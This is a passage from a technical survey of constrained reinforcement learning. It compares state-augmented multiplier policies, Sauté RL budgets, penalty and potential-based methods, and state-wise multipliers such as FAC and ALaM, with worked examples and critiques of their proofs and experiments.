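An agent with memory can solve the task without randomness by repeating the sequence R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2. Its choice at R0 depends on which region it has neglected. A multiplier can supply this memory, because it is a running total of past shortfalls as long as it stays above zero.

Training produces one policy π(a | s, λ) that should maximise the Lagrangian for every λ in a chosen range:

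1. Sample a state and a value of λ.
2. Compute the reward r − λ(c − d), summed over the limits if there are several.
3. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

The multiplier does not follow the costs during training. It starts to do so in deployment:

1. Set λ to zero.
2. Run the policy with the current λ for an epoch of T_0 steps and record the average cost.
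3. Update λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ(average cost − d)).
4. Return to step 2, for as long as the agent operates.

In the two-action problem, the trained policy takes action A when λ is below 1 and action B when it is above 1. With η_λ = 0.04, λ rises by 0.02 per epoch and reaches 1 after 50 epochs. From then on, the agent alternates between A and B, and λ stays within about 0.02 of 1. The excess cost while λ rises to 1 is 25 units, half of what the ordinary primal-dual loop accumulates while λ rises to 2.

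The limit d does not affect training, because λd is the same for every action. One trained policy can therefore work for any limit whose multipliers fall within the training range.

### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee concerns the sequence of states and actions in deployment. It rests on three stated assumptions:

- Some policy meets every limit with room to spare.
- At every step, each cost is within B of its limit.
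- The average cost over an epoch is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average cost.

The policy must also maximise the Lagrangian exactly for each λ, which a trained network does only approximately. Under these conditions, the long-run average of every cost is within its limit with probability one, and the expected long-run reward is at most η_λB²/2 below the optimum.

The proof that average costs meet their limits is by contradiction. If a cost stayed above its limit on average, λ would grow without bound. But the update is a noisy subgradient step on the convex dual function D, so it tends to move λ back toward the minimizers of D whenever D(λ) is well above its minimum. Slater's condition ensures that the region where this may fail is bounded, so λ cannot grow without bound.

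To bound the reward, the proof expands the square of λ, as in the proof for the average policy, and shows that the average of λ(d − cost) is at most η_λB²/2. D(λ) is the reward plus λ(d − cost), and it is never less than the best constrained reward. So, on average, the reward falls short of the best constrained reward by at most η_λB²/2.

In the monitoring task with η_λ = 0.5 and B = 2/3, the bound allows a shortfall of 0.11 from an optimum of 0.33. The proof uses B to bound the length of the whole vector of violations, although the assumption bounds each violation separately. With m limits, it is safer to multiply the bound by m, which gives 0.22 here because m = 2. A smaller η_λ tightens the bound but makes the multipliers' initial climb longer.

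The third assumption is doubtful for short epochs, because the agent starts each epoch in the state where the previous one ended. An appendix to the paper replaces this assumption with a requirement that epochs be long enough to make the bias small. The guarantee on the limits still holds, but the reward bound loosens by the remaining bias, and the dual function must also rise fast enough away from λ*.

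### Experiments on monitoring tasks

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the three-state task for 1,000 epochs of 10 steps with η_λ = 0.5. The probability of staying in R1 jumped between 0 and 1 in the same epoch that λ1 passed 1. No single epoch had the required share of time in R1, but the average over all epochs was 1/3.

An ordinary primal-dual method also met the requirements on average over 400,000 epochs. However, its policy took about 8,000 epochs to switch after λ1 passed 1, because it had to relearn the other behaviour each time. Both λ1 and the temporary violation grew during the delay. The multiplier step was 200 times smaller in this run, so the epoch counts aren't directly comparable. A policy that takes λ as an input avoids the relearning at any step size.

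In a larger test on a 10 × 10 square, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. Training took a million policy gradient iterations. With the first region's multiplier at 5 and the others at zero, the agent moved to the first region. With two multipliers high, it went to either of the two corresponding regions. In deployment, the agent updated λ after every step with η_λ = 0.01. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

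This supports the claim about limits but does not test near-optimality, because the task had no reward besides the requirements. The optimal multipliers are therefore zero, and at zero every policy has the same Lagrangian value. The requirements also added up to only half of the agent's time, which left plenty of slack.

### What deployment requires

Training has to cover the multipliers that deployment will produce. For small η_λ, the Slater bound caps λ1 + λ2 in the monitoring task at 2, which is also the sum at the optimum. The number of combinations is a larger obstacle, since ten values per multiplier give 100 combinations for two limits and a million for six.

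The agent must also measure its costs while it operates. This rules out costs that only a simulator can compute, such as the exact distance to a person the robot's sensors cannot see.

A robot can break the limits during any single stretch of operation. In the two-action problem with η_λ = 0.04, the average cost exceeds the limit by 0.25 after 100 epochs and by 0.025 after 1,000. A robot may completely neglect one of its tasks for a few minutes, which is normal for this method. Unlike a robot that keeps one policy drawn from the average policy, each robot here brings its own average costs back toward the limits over time. It also stores only one network.

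### Wireless networks and teams of agents

Wireless networks suit these conditions well because they run continuously, measure every user's data rate, and often have limits on long-run averages. In *State-Augmented Learnable Algorithms for Resource Management in Wireless Networks*, Naderi Alizadeh, Eisen and Ribeiro (2022) gave the policy the current state of the network and one multiplier per constraint as inputs. For power control, they used a graph neural network, which processes the links between transmitters and receivers. They report better results than the baselines in a range of simulations.

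Starting every multiplier at zero makes the network neglect weak users at first. *A State-Augmented Approach for Learning Optimal Resource Management Decisions in Wireless Networks* (2022) adds a regression model that estimates the optimal multipliers and starts deployment from those estimates. This noticeably shortened the initial period of neglect, but it also lowered the average rate in the early steps, because a larger multiplier leaves less weight on the network's overall performance. In the two-action problem, starting at λ = 1 would remove the 25 units of excess cost.

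*Fast State-Augmented Learning for Wireless Resource Allocation with Dual Variable Regression* (2025) uses a second graph neural network for this estimate. It also changes training to draw multipliers from the path that the update rule follows, which concentrates training on combinations that occur in deployment. The paper reports a substantial improvement. Calvo-Fullana, with other co-authors, has extended the method to teams of agents in a 2024 paper on task assignment and a 2026 paper in which agents reach agreement through a consensus procedure.

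### Sauté RL and the remaining budget

Sootla and colleagues object that a multiplier is not an intuitive measure of risk during an episode. Their method, Sauté RL, gives the policy the remaining cost budget z instead, and it has no multiplier at all. The budget starts at d and changes after every step:

z ← (z − c(s, a))/γ_c

where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. The division accounts for later costs counting less. In their experiments γ_c is 1, and the policy sees z as a fraction of d. With a budget of 25, ten unsafe steps reduce this fraction from 1 to 0.6.

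While z is at least zero, the agent receives its normal reward. Once z is negative, it receives a penalty −n at every step instead. Costs are never negative, so in the undiscounted case an overspent budget stays overspent, and checking z at every step is equivalent to checking the total at the end.

For any finite n, this is an ordinary Markov decision process in the pair (s, z), so standard algorithms apply unchanged. As n grows, the optimal values converge, under mild continuity conditions, to those of the problem with an infinite penalty. If that problem has a solution with finite value, the solution stays within the budget with probability one.

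This limit is much stricter than that of a CMDP. In the bridge task, a budget of 0.01 cannot cover a crossing that costs 1, so the agent always takes the detour and earns 4 instead of 4.02. However, the stricter limit does not always reduce the reward. If the two-action problem lasts ten steps with a budget of 5, the agent can take A five times and then B five times, which earns as much as the best policy under the average limit and never exceeds the budget.

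Sootla and colleagues tested each method on 100 episodes for each of five random seeds. On a pendulum task with a budget of 30, the Sauté versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC stayed within budget in every episode, while the Lagrangian versions and CPO did not. On a double pendulum, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO stayed within budget on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others.

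In Sootla and colleagues' ablations on the double pendulum, a policy that could not see the budget left part of it unused and did worse at the task. Without the penalty, the policy behaved like unconstrained TRPO. Raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with extreme costs, but values of 10,000 and above brought some back, which they attribute to numerical problems.

Policies trained with a budget of 60 also did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets. Drawing the training budget at random between 5 and 100 made the policies safer still. Sootla and colleagues present this flexibility as an advantage over the multiplier method, whose developers did not test for it. As noted above, though, that method's training does not depend on the limit either.

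The guarantee weakened on harder tasks. On Safety Gym, a few episodes exceeded the budget, and a few others gave up on the task to stay within it. Sauté RL also does not prevent violations during training, and the paper does not address several constraints at once. It describes its probability-one guarantee as similar to the multiplier method's, but Sauté RL limits each episode, whereas the multiplier method limits an average over an infinite run.

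### A penalty on every episode over the limit

A softer penalty can leave room for an occasional violation. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, give the policy the cost accumulated so far. The reward is unchanged until the total C passes the limit. At that step, the agent pays κ times the whole total, and afterwards κ times each further cost. Dividing each penalty by γ^t cancels the discount, so an episode over the limit loses κC in return. The objective becomes

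J_R − κ · E[C if C > d, otherwise 0]

They argue that this assigns blame more precisely than a Lagrangian, which penalises cost in every episode alike. They prove that any κ of at least

(Ψ_free − Ψ_strict)/φ

makes the optimal policy meet the expected-cost limit. Ψ_free is the best reward without a limit, and Ψ_strict is the best reward if no episode may exceed it. φ is the limit minus the largest expected cost that any policy can incur from episodes within the limit.

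The bound can be very loose. In the bridge task, it is (6 − 4)/0.01 = 200, although any κ above 2 stops all crossings. The policy that never crosses meets the limit but earns only 4, which is not optimal. In the ten-step version of the two-action problem, a policy can incur a cost of exactly 5 in every episode, so φ is zero and no finite κ satisfies the condition.

Other forms of the penalty correspond to different risk limits. If the penalty is a constant per step instead of the agent's cost, the optimal policy also solves a problem that limits the probability of exceeding d. If the penalty is only the excess over d, the limit is on the average excess. In both cases, κ determines the limit, which the designer learns only after optimizing the policy.

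In practice, Jiang and colleagues start with a chosen κ and reduce it by 5%, down to a fixed floor, whenever the highest cost among recent episodes is below the limit. κ never rises, so the method cannot correct a starting value that is too low, the way a multiplier update would. They concede that the starting value and the floor may need tuning for each task.

They tested versions of SAC and of DQN, an algorithm for discrete actions, on an 8 × 8 grid with a cost limit of 2. Both met the limit after 1,000 episodes. A method based on Lyapunov functions earned more reward but incurred over twice the permitted cost. The comparison included no Lagrangian baseline, so it does not test their main argument. Their SAC version also selects only actions that keep past and predicted future cost within the limit, which makes the effect of the penalty harder to isolate.

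### A bounded reward for tasks that never end

A continuing task has no episode after which a budget could start afresh. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, published in September 2026, therefore track the total violation z over the whole run. Each step adds c − d to z, which becomes negative when the agent has been safer than necessary. The reward is

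r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′)

where z′ is the value after the step. The function Φ, known as a Huber potential, is zero for negative z, Λz²/(2W) up to z = W, and a straight line of slope Λ beyond that.

The potential differences cancel when summed, so the total reshaped reward is the total original reward minus the final value of Φ. The penalty at each step also stays bounded, whereas Sauté RL's penalty is infinite and a quadratic potential's would grow with z.

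The slope of Φ acts as a multiplier. It rises in proportion to the total violation until it reaches Λ, so it behaves like the usual update with step size Λ/W and a cap of Λ. The paper sets Λ = 2/ξ and W = √T, where ξ is the Slater margin and T is the number of steps. In the two-action problem with T = 10,000, this gives Λ = 4 and W = 100. The slope reaches λ* = 1 at z = 25, and beyond that point the penalty for overspending exceeds the extra reward. The average violation is then 25/10,000 = 0.0025.

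Using z instead of a multiplier helps the analysis. Changing λ changes the reward that the agent plans with, and earlier proofs give slower rates because they have to control this variation. With z in the state, the reward function is fixed. The agent can predict how its own actions will change z, so it only needs to learn the original transition probabilities.

The algorithm estimates these probabilities, adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, and plans over blocks of √T steps. With high probability, its total reward is within order √T of the optimum, ignoring logarithmic factors, and its total violation is also of order √T. The best previous efficient algorithms for this class of problems had bounds of order T^(2/3). The class includes the monitoring task, where some policies stay in one region forever.

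The theorem applies to tabular problems and assumes that an optimal stationary policy exists whose long-run averages do not depend on the starting state. The algorithm must also be given the costs and rewards, the Slater margin, and bounds on how much the optimal policy's long-term prospects differ between states. Its running time grows as T^(5/2), because it plans over a fine grid of values of z. At T = 32,000, the length of the paper's experiment, the grid has up to 23 million points for each original state.

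In that experiment, on a small chain of states, the method had lower regret and violation than an earlier primal-dual algorithm, averaged over ten runs. The experiment measures violation as a net total, as in the theorem for the average policy. Since Φ is zero for negative z, an agent that has built up a large surplus can use all of it on consecutive unsafe steps without penalty.

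## A separate multiplier for each state

Sauté RL limits the cost of every episode. Most primal-dual methods limit an average, and part of that average is over starting states. Suppose that a robot starts in one of two places with equal probability, and that its expected cost is 2 from the first and 16 from the second. Its average cost is 9, so it meets a limit of 10, but it exceeds that limit by 60% whenever it starts in the second place. A state-wise constraint removes this averaging:

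V_C(s) ≤ d for every starting state s

Here V_C(s) is the expected cost from s onward. Each of these inequalities needs its own multiplier, so λ becomes a function λ(s).

### What an average limit trades away

The two-action problem can be extended to two equally likely starting states, X and Y. Action A has a cost of 1 in both states, but its reward is 3 in X and only 1 in Y. Action B has zero reward and zero cost, and the cost limit is 0.5.

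Under an average limit, the best policy always takes A in X and never in Y. It earns 1.5 on average, but its cost from X is 1, which is twice the limit. Any single multiplier between 1 and 3 produces this policy, because A is worth 3 − λ in X and 1 − λ in Y. Under a state-wise limit, the best policy takes A half the time in each state and earns 1.0 on average. The multipliers are λ(X) = 3 and λ(Y) = 1.

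Even with a single multiplier λ, the policy is more cautious in some states than in others, because it maximises Q_R(s, a) − λQ_C(s, a) and the cost critic Q_C is near zero where no action leads to cost. A function λ(s) also lets the weight on cost relative to reward vary by state.

The state-wise limit also adds ties. In this example, the average limit leaves no tie at λ = 2, but the state-wise limit makes A and B tie in both states. Each state's policy and multiplier can then oscillate, as in the original two-action problem.

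### The state-wise Lagrangian and the meaning of λ(s)

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, start from the obvious Lagrangian, which in the notation used here is

J_R − Σ_s Λ(s)(V_C(s) − d)

The sum runs over every starting state from which some policy can meet the limit. An algorithm cannot compute it, because it does not know which states these are and a continuous space has infinitely many. Multiplying each inequality by the probability ρ(s) of starting in s leaves the constraint unchanged, since ρ(s) is positive. With Λ(s) = ρ(s)λ(s), the sum becomes an average that the algorithm can estimate from samples:

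L(π, λ) = E_{s∼ρ}[V_R(s) − λ(s)(V_C(s) − d)]

For a small table of states, the multiplier update is the usual one, applied state by state:

λ(s) ← max(0, λ(s) + η_λ(V_C(s) − d))

The value that λ(s) settles at has a meaning:

- **Zero:** the policy stays below the limit from s without being pushed.
- **Positive and finite:** the limit binds, so the cost from s equals d.
- **Growing without bound:** no policy meets the limit from s, so the violation is positive at every update.

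Ma and colleagues illustrate this with emergency braking. A car can brake at up to 5 m/s², must stop before an obstacle, and gets more reward for braking gently. At 8 m/s, it needs at least 6.4 m to stop. From 10 m away, it can stop by braking at 3.2 m/s², but the reward favours gentler braking, so λ(s) is positive. From 5 m away, a collision is unavoidable and λ(s) keeps growing.

In practice, it is hard to tell a multiplier that will stay finite from one that will keep growing. At exactly 6.4 m only full braking works, and any sufficiently large multiplier enforces it. Training also stops after finitely many updates, so every multiplier ends up finite. Ma and colleagues therefore set a threshold at the ratio of the average sizes of the reward and cost gradients, which was 2 in their navigation experiments. That ratio is closer to a typical multiplier than to a very large one. If each state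 in the X and Y example has its own policy parameter, the same calculation also gives a threshold of 2, which wrongly labels X, where λ = 3, as a state that no policy can make safe.

### Feasible Actor-Critic

Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC) adds a multiplier network λ_w(s), with parameters w, to SAC. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units. The policy maximises Q_R − λ_w(s)(Q_C − d) plus the entropy bonus, averaged over states in the replay buffer. The multiplier network climbs the average of λ_w(s)(Q_C(s, a) − d), so each sampled state contributes the gradient

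(Q_C(s, a) − d) ∇_w λ_w(s)

To stabilize training in the navigation tasks, the algorithm updates the policy after every 4 critic steps and the multiplier network after every 12. It also leaves the multiplier network untrained until the estimated cost is close to the limit, which should stop early violations from building up in λ. Ma and colleagues chose this delayed start instead of a PID controller, and they concede that oscillation remains a problem.

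They prove that if every starting state can be safe, a policy that meets the state-wise limit also meets the average limit, because an average of numbers that are all at most d is at most d. The converse fails, as the policy for X and Y showed.

According to the paper's other theorem, under convexity assumptions, the best state-wise policy earns at least as much as the best policy under the average limit. When every starting state can be safe, this can hold only with equality, because any policy that meets the limit in every state also meets it on average. The proof also relies on an incorrect lemma, that minimising a jointly convex function over one variable leaves a concave function of the other. The result is convex. For example, minimising (x − y)² + x² over y gives x².

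In the experiments on three speed-limited robots, FAC earned a higher return than CPO, the best baseline whose average speed stayed within the limit. The return was 1% higher on HalfCheetah, 69% higher on Walker2d and 12% higher on Ant. The navigation tasks limited unsafe steps to 10%, which Ma and colleagues converted into a discounted limit of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. The last column shows how many of 100 test episodes had more than 10% unsafe steps.

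| Task | Method | Return | Unsafe steps | Episodes over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button | FAC | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 |
| Point-Button | TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 |
| Point-Button | PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 |
| Point-Button | CPO | 25.7 | 13.2% | 73 |
| Car-Goal | FAC | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| Car-Goal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
| Car-Goal | PPO-Lagrangian | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |
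| Car-Goal | CPO | 18.6 | 16.7% | 77 |

The large fall in dangerous episodes may not be due entirely to λ(s). A policy whose average is 10% will exceed 10% in about half of its episodes, whereas FAC's average was well below the limit. A single multiplier with a limit of 6% might have had a similar effect, but Ma and colleagues did not test this. FAC also learned from stored data with SAC, while the three baselines used PPO or TRPO. Its return was the lowest in both tasks, so their summary claim of higher average rewards holds only for the speed-limited robots.

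In the episodes examined, the multipliers tracked danger. In one, λ(s) rose above 2 while a moving block was in the robot's way, and the robot turned and waited. The multiplier fell once the block was out of the way, and it reached zero as the robot approached its goal.

### Limiting the worst moment

FAC still adds up costs over time. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that a car must keep its distance at every moment, not on average. They describe safety with a function h(s) that is at most zero in safe states, and limit its largest value along the trajectory:

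V_h(s) = max over t of h(s_t), starting from s_0 = s

For a drone that must fly between heights 0.5 and 1.5, h is the larger of 0.5 − z and z − 1.5, where z is its height. If the drone flies at heights 1.4, 1.45, 1.6 and 1.5, the values of h are −0.1, −0.05, 0.1 and 0. V_h is the largest of these, 0.1, so the safe steps do not offset the violation at 1.6.

A critic can learn V_h because it satisfies a recursion in which s′ is the next state:

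V_h(s) = max(h(s), V_h(s′))

The feasible set of a policy contains the states with V_h(s) ≤ 0, from which the policy stays safe forever. The largest feasible set contains every state from which some policy can stay safe forever. A state can be safe now and still lie outside the largest feasible set, like the car at 5 m.

To make the critic converge, Yu and colleagues train it on a discounted target, (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max(h(s), V_h(s′)). Discounting weakens the guarantee. Suppose a robot stays one unit inside the boundary for ten steps and then crosses it by 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value ten steps before the crossing is about −0.005, so the state counts as feasible.

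#### The cap on λ(s)

The Lagrangian is E_{s∼ρ}[V_R(s) − λ(s)V_h(s)]. The multipliers of starting states outside the largest feasible set would grow without bound, so Yu and colleagues cap λ(s) at λ_max. A high cap makes the safety term dominate in these states. They prove that as λ_max goes to infinity, the capped problem gives the intended policy, which maximises reward where safety is possible and minimises the worst violation elsewhere.

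The proof treats the policy's choice in each state as independent of its choices in other states. But a neural network shares its parameters across states, so a high cap on λ can do harm. If 1% of starting states are infeasible and have λ = 1,000, while the rest have λ near 1, the infeasible states together carry about ten times the weight of all the others.

#### Timescales

The convergence proof assumes the three timescales described earlier, with the multiplier slowest and the gaps growing without limit. The policy then converges to a local optimum in problems with finitely many states and actions.

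The drone experiment began with such a separation, with learning rates of 10⁻⁴ for the critic, 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the policy and 6 × 10⁻⁷ for the multiplier. But the schedule lowered the critic's and policy's rates to the same final value, 10⁻⁶, so the gap between them closed during training instead of growing.

#### Experiments

Yu and colleagues first tested the method on a point mass with limited acceleration, for which a numerical solver gives the exact largest feasible set. The learned set closely matched the exact one. In another task, a drone had to follow a circle of radius 1 centred at height 1 while staying between heights 0.5 and 1.5. Only a third of the circle lies between these heights. Training runs started at heights from 0.25 to 1.75, so some starting states were infeasible.

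Over five runs, the method learned a policy that never left the allowed band and followed the circle closely within that band. SAC-Lagrangian and a fixed penalty tracked the circle better but broke the height limits. A method with a hand-designed barrier function stayed within the limits by flying horizontally, so it hardly followed the circle. A PPO version also had the lowest violation rates on three Safety Gym tasks, with returns similar to or better than those of the baselines.

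These results favour the worst-case constraint. They do not isolate the effect of the separate multipliers, because SAC-Lagrangian used a different constraint as well as a single λ. Yu and colleagues note that their method causes more violations early in training, since it explores up to the edge of the feasible set.

### How a shared network distorts the multiplier step

In a table, a violation in one state changes only that state's multiplier. In a network, a gradient step on w changes λ everywhere. If F(s) is the violation in state s, one step with step size η changes the multiplier in another state s′ by about

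η Σ_s F(s) ∇λ_w(s) · ∇λ_w(s′)

The dot product measures how similar the two states look to the network. Zhang, Yang and colleagues argue in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that this worsens the oscillation of ordinary multipliers.

Suppose a hazardous state has a violation of 1 and a safe neighbour has a violation of −0.2, and that the multiplier's gradients at the two states each have length 1 and a dot product of 0.9. The hazard's multiplier should rise by η and the neighbour's should fall by 0.2η. Instead, the hazard's rises by 0.82η and the neighbour's rises by 0.7η. The policy then becomes too cautious in the safe state, and when the hazard's multiplier overshoots, the neighbour's does too.

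The network's output layer distorts the step further. Yu and colleagues keep λ positive with a softplus function, whose slope is 1 − e^(−λ). A gradient step on the raw output changes λ by the intended amount times the square of this slope. The same violation moves λ about 100 times further at λ = 3 than at λ = 0.1, so a penalty that starts near zero grows slowly at first.

Zhang and colleagues describe another problem, forgetting. Once the policy learns to avoid a hazard, the hazard appears less often in the training data, and updates for other states can erase its multiplier. The policy may then return to the hazard.

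### Regression towards a target

Their method, ALaM, makes two changes. It applies the augmented Lagrangian's quadratic penalty, with weight c, in each state, so the weight on cost responds to a violation before the network does. It also replaces gradient ascent on the multiplier with regression. The target for each state is

λ_target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + cF(s))

and the network minimises its squared distance from these targets. If the violations stay too large, the algorithm raises c by 1% at a time, up to 5.

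Regression can undo the spillover, but only with enough steps. In the example above, with c = 1 and a step size that corrects the error common to both states in one step, the neighbour's multiplier is still 0.26 above its starting value after five steps, although its target is 0.2 below that value. It first drops below its starting value at step 21. Zhang and colleagues take five steps per update, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

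Wherever the target is positive, the gradient of the squared error is −2cF(s)∇λ_w(s), so the first regression step is a gradient ascent step with a different step size. If the algorithm recomputed the target before each of the five steps, all of them would be ascent steps, except where the target is zero. The benefit of regression therefore depends on holding the target fixed while the network approaches it.

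### Theory and results for ALaM

Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge to an optimal solution of the dual problem, and that any policy the sequence keeps returning arbitrarily close to is optimal, in both cases in a weak sense. Weak convergence means that the average of λ(s) over any fixed region settles, even if its values at individual states do not. The proof has three main steps:

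1. Show that the multiplier update is a proximal step, which maximises the dual function minus a penalty on the distance moved.
2. Deduce that no update increases the distance to any optimal multiplier λ̂: ‖λ_{k+1} − λ̂‖² ≤ ‖λ_k − λ̂‖² − ‖λ_{k+1} − λ_k‖².
3. Sum over updates. The squared step lengths add up to at most the initial squared distance, so the steps shrink to zero, which forces the violations to zero too.

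The theorem gives no convergence rate, and its assumptions are strong. It assumes that the algorithm solves the policy problem exactly in each round, that the network reproduces every target, and that return is concave in the policy and the cost from each state is convex. Ding and colleagues' counterexample shows that the last assumption does not hold in general. The usual workaround is to rewrite the problem in terms of visit frequencies, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult with infinitely many multipliers.

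Step 2 also needs an optimal multiplier to exist. The strict constraint V_C(s) ≤ 0 sets a zero cost limit in every state, so a finite λ̂ is not guaranteed, just as with a single zero limit. The experiments avoid this by allowing a discounted cost of 0.1. With γ = 0.99, that tolerance permits an unsafe step that is certain to happen, if it is at least 230 steps away.

Zhang and colleagues combined ALaM with SAC and ran it on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 4 million steps per run. The baselines included SAC with a single multiplier, with FAC's network, and with a PID update, as well as a SAC version of APPO. ALaM had the best combination of return and cost after normalisation across tasks. The single multiplier and FAC's network both oscillated strongly. On the Button tasks, the single multiplier exceeded the cost limit, while FAC's network was too conservative. The PID update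 and the APPO version reduced the oscillation but often lowered return.

An ablation that kept the penalty but replaced regression with gradient ascent oscillated more and did worse on both measures, which is the best evidence for regression. Maps of λ(s) also looked physically sensible. As the robot's speed rose, the multiplier fell inside obstacles, because a fast robot leaves them sooner, and rose around them, because a fast robot needs room to brake. FAC's network instead gave almost uniformly high values at high speed.

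The size of ALaM's lead is harder to judge. Min-max normalisation scores methods on each task relative to the best and worst, so a poor baseline can compress the differences among the good ones. The two on-policy baselines, P3O and CRPO, do not reuse stored data and had only 4 million steps, whereas the original Safety Gym experiments used 10 million for Point and Car. The comparison is fairer to the SAC baselines, which share ALaM's base algorithm.

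### The case for a single multiplier

A clean test of λ(s) would change the multiplier and nothing else. The GUARD benchmark comes closest by design, because Zhao and colleagues run FAC and the ordinary Lagrangian on the same TRPO base. However, their printed objective for TRPO-FAC contains

E_s[λ(s)(J_C(π) − d)]

where J_C is the policy's average cost instead of the cost from s. The bracket is the same for every state, so it comes out of the expectation, and only the average of λ(s) matters. Code that followed this formula would be TRPO-Lagrangian with a more complicated way of storing one number. The formula may be a slip of notation, but a benchmark result for TRPO-FAC would say little about state-wise multipliers unless the code uses V_C(s).

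Noise raises a different doubt. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, point out that in a random environment the probability of staying safe forever is usually zero from every state. A strict worst-case constraint is then infeasible everywhere, and every λ(s) rises to its cap, which leaves nothing to distinguish one state from another. They show instead that over long horizons

P(still safe after t steps, starting from s) ≈ k φ(s) q^t

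where k is a constant, φ(s) measures how safe a state is relative to others, and q between 0 and 1 depends only on the policy. With q = 0.999, a start with kφ(s) = 1 has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and one with kφ(s) = 0.5 has an 18% chance, but both chances shrink by 0.1% per step.

A limit on q is a single constraint, so it needs only one multiplier, and the policy still learns from φ(s) which states are dangerous. The information about individual states is then in the critic, and Jang and colleagues argue that the success of constrained methods depends heavily on the critic's quality. In simulation, their own method matched modern baselines on return and safety but did not clearly beat them. The approximation also requires that the agent can get from any safe state to any other before it fails, which rules out tasks with moves between safe states that can't be undone.
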